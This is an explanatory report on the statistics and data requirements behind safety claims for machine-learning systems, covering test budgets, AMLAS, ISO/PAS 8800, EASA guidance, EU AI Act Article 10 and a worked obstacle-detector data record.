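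Adaptive testing would probably never select the dangerous requests. Every past model passed them, so the predicted chance of passing, p, is close to 1 and p(1 − p) is close to 0. The fix for both methods is to set aside the 20 dangerous requests before shrinking the rest of the set, run all 20 on every version and report the result separately.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has the budget to label 10,000 replies and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies in ordinary chats contains dangerous advice about medicines. Only ordinary traffic can support that figure. Under the 3/p rule, the developer needs about 3,000 random replies with no failures, but a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000 would pass that test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to two failures raises the required sample to about 6,300 replies, and the same model would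 then pass 87% of the time.

That leaves 3,700 replies for finding out what could go wrong. The developer might use 2,500 of them to test 250 hard prompts ten times each. If a prompt produces dangerous advice 20% of the time, ten replies have an 89% chance of including at least one dangerous answer, compared with 20% for a single reply. The remaining 1,200 could cover 600 matched pairs of safe and unsafe questions about medicines. If the model is consistent on 90% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

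The developer should run the hard cases and pairs first, because fixing any problems they reveal changes the model that the claim is about. The developer then draws the 6,300 ordinary replies from the final version. People should check every reply that a judge model flags, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000 would produce about six false alarms, and the claim allows only two failures. They should also check a sample of the replies the judge passed.

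Other claims call for a different division:

| Claim | Ordinary | Hard | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 ordinary reply in 1,000 contains dangerous advice about medicines | 6,300 | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| The agent never makes a payment without permission | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Small changes of wording do not turn a refusal into harmful help | 500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |

Only the 6,300 comes from a formula; the other figures are matters of judgement, though there are clear reasons for adjusting them. If 1 task in 1,000 gives the agent an opportunity to make an unauthorized payment, 6,300 ordinary tasks contain about six opportunities, while every hard or borderline task can contain one. Even 9,000 hard or borderline tasks without a failure would not prove that the agent never makes an unauthorized payment. The smaller ordinary sample is meant to catch failures that nobody thought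 to write a test for.

Sometimes the test budget is too small however it is divided. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary replies without a failure, three times the whole budget. The developer then has to find more money, settle for a weaker claim or use importance sampling, which risks missing a failure mode.

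## What must be shown about the data before others accept the claim?

A developer who has tested a system still has to convince people who did not see the tests, such as a regulator, an independent assessor or a customer. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that connects evidence to the claim that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

### Where data enters the argument

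*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to write a safety case for a learned component. The developer starts with a requirement on the whole system and translates it into one that a model can meet or fail. In the paper's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing. The corresponding requirement on the model is that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

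For the obstacle detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time. An analysis of the whole car has to show that a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 is low enough, and tests have to show that the detector achieves it. The test results support this claim only if the images represent the obstacles the car will meet, so the safety case needs a separate argument about the images. AMLAS divides that argument into the claim that the developer asked for the right data and the claim that the data sets match the request.

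AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), the international guidance for cars, makes a similar assumption. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on someone having already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

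The conversion between miss rate and risk of death can matter more than the tests. Suppose a car meets one near obstacle every 100 hours, and one miss in 50 kills someone. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 then means one death in 5 million hours, which is twenty times the risk Dietterich allowed for his self-driving lorry. Flawless test data would not reveal that this limit on the miss rate was too lax.

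### Four properties of a data set

AMLAS asks for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Relevant data match the conditions in which the system will be used. For a car's camera, that excludes aerial views of the road, because the camera will never record the road from the air.

Complete data cover every way those conditions vary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognizes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that full coverage is impractical for most systems, and ask the developer to explain why each gap is harmless. Coverage also gives only weak support for a claim about probability. If the system passes one test in a combination, its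 failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

Accurate data have the right labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the settled labels.

Balance is about how many samples each group contributes. Hawkins and colleagues criticize a DeepMind model that predicts kidney failure, because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Suppose such a model is wrong for 1% of men and 10% of women. On data with the same mix of patients, its error rate would be 1.6%, but in a hospital with equal numbers of men and women it would be 5.5%.

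### Keeping test data away from the developers

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the development data and use the internal test data to choose between candidate models. The testers use the verification data, which the developers have never seen, only once the developers consider a model ready for release.

Verification data should be hidden from developers because a developer who sees a failing image can add it to the training data, and the model will then pass on that image without having learned to handle others like it. AMLAS therefore asks testers to log how they kept the data hidden. It also recommends more independence between developers and testers for more critical systems, up to having separate organizations do the development and verification.

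The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* also requires test data to be disjoint from training data. Separate files are not enough if they contain successive frames of the same video. A draft European standard on data sets addresses this problem more directly. Its June 2025 version includes "semantic independence of testing data", according to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. A tester of the obstacle detector could get closer to this independence by keeping whole drives or whole neighbourhoods out of the training data.

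### Rules for cars, aircraft and the European market

The data chapter of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers a data set's life from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. According to the document's introduction, AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles that each project uses to write its own argument.

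Companies therefore have to supply the measurable targets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2025) proposes tracing each safety requirement to a number that someone can check in the data. Typical specifications for driving data include a minimum number of unique traffic lights and the distance driven in each country. Counting unique objects is useful because a thousand images of one traffic light would satisfy a simple image count.

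Developers also have to decide which components need such an argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The conventional analysis, which looks for malfunctions, gave unintended activation the lowest rating because the driver remains responsible. A second analysis considered cases where everything works as designed but the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, and found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The images used to train the software to recognise suitable roads therefore need a safety argument, even though the conventional rating would have exempted them.

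Aviation rules for AI are still being written. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for particular areas of aviation.

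EASA's approach centres on learning assurance, meaning evidence that the developer managed the data and the training properly. Its *MLEAP final deliverable* reports on research into the methods this requires. The report covers the completeness and representativeness of data, unusual "corner cases", and independent verification of both the data and the trained model.

Whether a dataset is complete depends on the domain that the applicant defines, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining it. For example, a set of landings at 2.5 to 3.5 degrees would be complete for a runway detector whose domain is that range. If the domain ran from 1 to 7 degrees, as in Moss and colleagues' study, the same set would leave most of it untested.

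Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, *Data and Data Governance*, will set legally binding data requirements for "high-risk" systems. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must state what they assume the data measure and represent, identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and say how they could close those gaps.

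None of this applies yet in December 2026. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

| Systems | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
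| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 10 affects aircraft indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Cars also remain under their own approval laws.

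One of the missing standards, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is still a draft. It defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Until such measures exist, developers and regulators can disagree about what "sufficiently representative" means.

### When representative data contain too little danger

Representative data contain few dangerous cases, because dangerous cases are rare. In the first obstacle-detector example, only 100 of 10,000 images showed a near obstacle. Adding 2,000 more such images would test the detector much better, but the set would no longer represent ordinary driving. The four documents deal with this conflict in different ways.

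| Document | Approach |
|---|---|
| AMLAS | Development data may follow normal operation, while a separate verification set concentrates on difficult conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Each project justifies its data in its own safety argument |
| EASA's MLEAP report | One task covers representative data and corner cases together |
| Article 10 | Several data sets may meet the requirements in combination |

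AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, calls for verification data that test the model "to breaking point", provided that the conditions could occur in service. Its example is a foggy, rainy, icy road with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Article 10 seems to allow this too, since a developer could combine an ordinary sample with a set of dangerous cases.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) defines good test data as data that expose defects. Its method adds images that fill gaps in coverage, then checks whether the model's score falls. If it does, the new images are worth keeping. The score fell in both of the paper's trials, one on a stop-sign recognizer and the other on a system that finds railway tracks.

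A lower score after a tester adds images shows that the new images are harder, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in service. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 3,000 representative near obstacles, and a tester adds 500 difficult images on which it misses 100. The miss rate rises from 1% to 3.7%, although the detector has not changed. Both sets are useful as long as the tester records which images belong to which. Without that record, nobody can recover the 1% once the sets are merged. AMLAS requires a log of the decisions made in collecting the data, and that log is a good place to record each image's chance of selection, so that later readers can calculate the importance weights.

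### Data as the specification

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) concludes that training data specify a machine-learning component, much as written requirements specify ordinary software. *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson) similarly describes data as encoding the requirements for the model. If no training image shows a person in a wheelchair, the specification omits that case, and a test set with the same omission will not reveal it.

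Engineers have few tools for writing such a specification. The National Academies call for better ways to:

- map how data vary, from raw signals up to the meaning of a scene
- generate scenarios from an analysis of the operating domain
- plan data collection to meet stated requirements, and help people label the results well

They also want public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers could then try to keep risk below a limit for a range of possible operating distributions, not just one.

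A model can learn the wrong thing even from data that has all four AMLAS properties. Suppose every night image with an obstacle came from a camera that adds a slight blue tint, and every night image of an empty road came from a different camera. A detector could learn to recognize the tint instead of the obstacle. The National Academies note that developers can break such a link by changing the training data, but only if they anticipate it. A tester could look for it by photographing the same scenes with both cameras.

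### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

General-purpose language models have no fixed operating domain, so an assessor has no list of conditions for checking whether the data is complete. The National Academies also consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for such models. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the test prompts and how the developer chose them.

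Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to describe the tests behind their assessments of the most serious risks. They also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what the prompts look like, but they are a weak check on quality. If a tenth of the prompts are faulty, five random samples have a 59% chance of including no faulty ones. The samples also cannot show which kinds of prompt the developer left out.

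*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) outlines an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The argument starts with the ways attackers could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, and links the results to that claim. The model's failure on these tasks is evidence of safety only if a model capable of the real attacks would have passed them.

OpenAI's publications show how much readers can learn from knowing how data was selected. Readers who know where its "challenging prompts" come from will not mistake the failure rate on those prompts for the rate in ordinary use. They can also tell from OpenAI's description of its simulated deployments which users the forecast covers, but they cannot check the sample because the conversations are private.

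Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which defeats the purpose of keeping verification data hidden. A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing the rule used to select the prompts and showing the prompts themselves only to an independent assessor.

### A data record for the obstacle detector

A short record can give an assessor most of the information needed for the argument. The example below is for an imaginary test in which the detector missed nothing.

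| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets without snow, at up to 50 km/h, version 7 misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles that come inside stopping distance, with 95% confidence |
| Operating distribution | Near obstacles that laser scanners on 200 cars recorded in one city over a year: 1% in rain at night, 4% in low sun, 95% in other conditions |
| Sampling rule | A random draw of 500 obstacles in rain at night, 500 in low sun and 3,000 in other conditions; one image of each; none from drives that supplied training data |
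| Weights | 0.08 for rain at night, 0.32 for low sun, 1.27 for other conditions |
| Stopping rule | Exactly 4,000 images, with no claim if the detector misses any; no earlier version took this test |
| Label error | Reviewers caught 980 of 1,000 misses that the testers planted among the results |
| Untested conditions | Snow, other cities, higher speeds, and obstacles that the laser scanner does not register |

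When a fixed plan like this one produces no misses, the largest importance weight determines the bound, because any undetected misses could all be in the group that the tests cover least relative to real use. The bound is 3 × 1.27 / 4,000, or 0.095%, just below the 0.1% limit.

Leaving out the weights would matter least. A reader who treated the 4,000 images as a simple random sample would get a bound of 0.075%, which is too low but leads to the same conclusion. The reader could also recalculate the weights from the other entries.

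Label error has a larger effect. The reviewers overlook 2% of misses, which raises the bound to 0.097%. If they overlooked 10%, the bound would be 0.105% and the claim would fail. Without this entry, an assessor cannot tell which rate applies.

The claim holds as long as rain at night and low sun each make up less than about a sixth of near obstacles in the operating distribution, so it does not depend on their exact shares. But if the record did not include the shares, the assessor would have to allow for a city where almost every near obstacle appears in rain at night. Only 500 images cover that condition, so the bound would be 0.6%, six times the limit.

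Snow could also defeat the claim if the record omitted it. If 2% of near obstacles appeared in snow and the detector missed a tenth of them, snow would add 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate. Since the claim excludes snow, the safety case also has to show that the car will not drive itself in snow. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for a pedestrian detector designed for daylight, in which the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

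Without the stopping rule, an assessor could not rule out that the developer had tested ten versions and reported the one that passed, so the stated 95% confidence would no longer hold.

Omitting the sampling rule does the most damage. If the 3,000 images from other conditions were ten frames each of 300 obstacles, the bound would be about 0.95%, nearly ten times the limit. If just 155 of the 3,000 images were also in the training data, too few independent tests would remain to support the claim. A developer can estimate the shares again from new drives or have reviewers recheck the labels, but if nobody recorded how the test images were chosen, the developer has to start again with a new sample.
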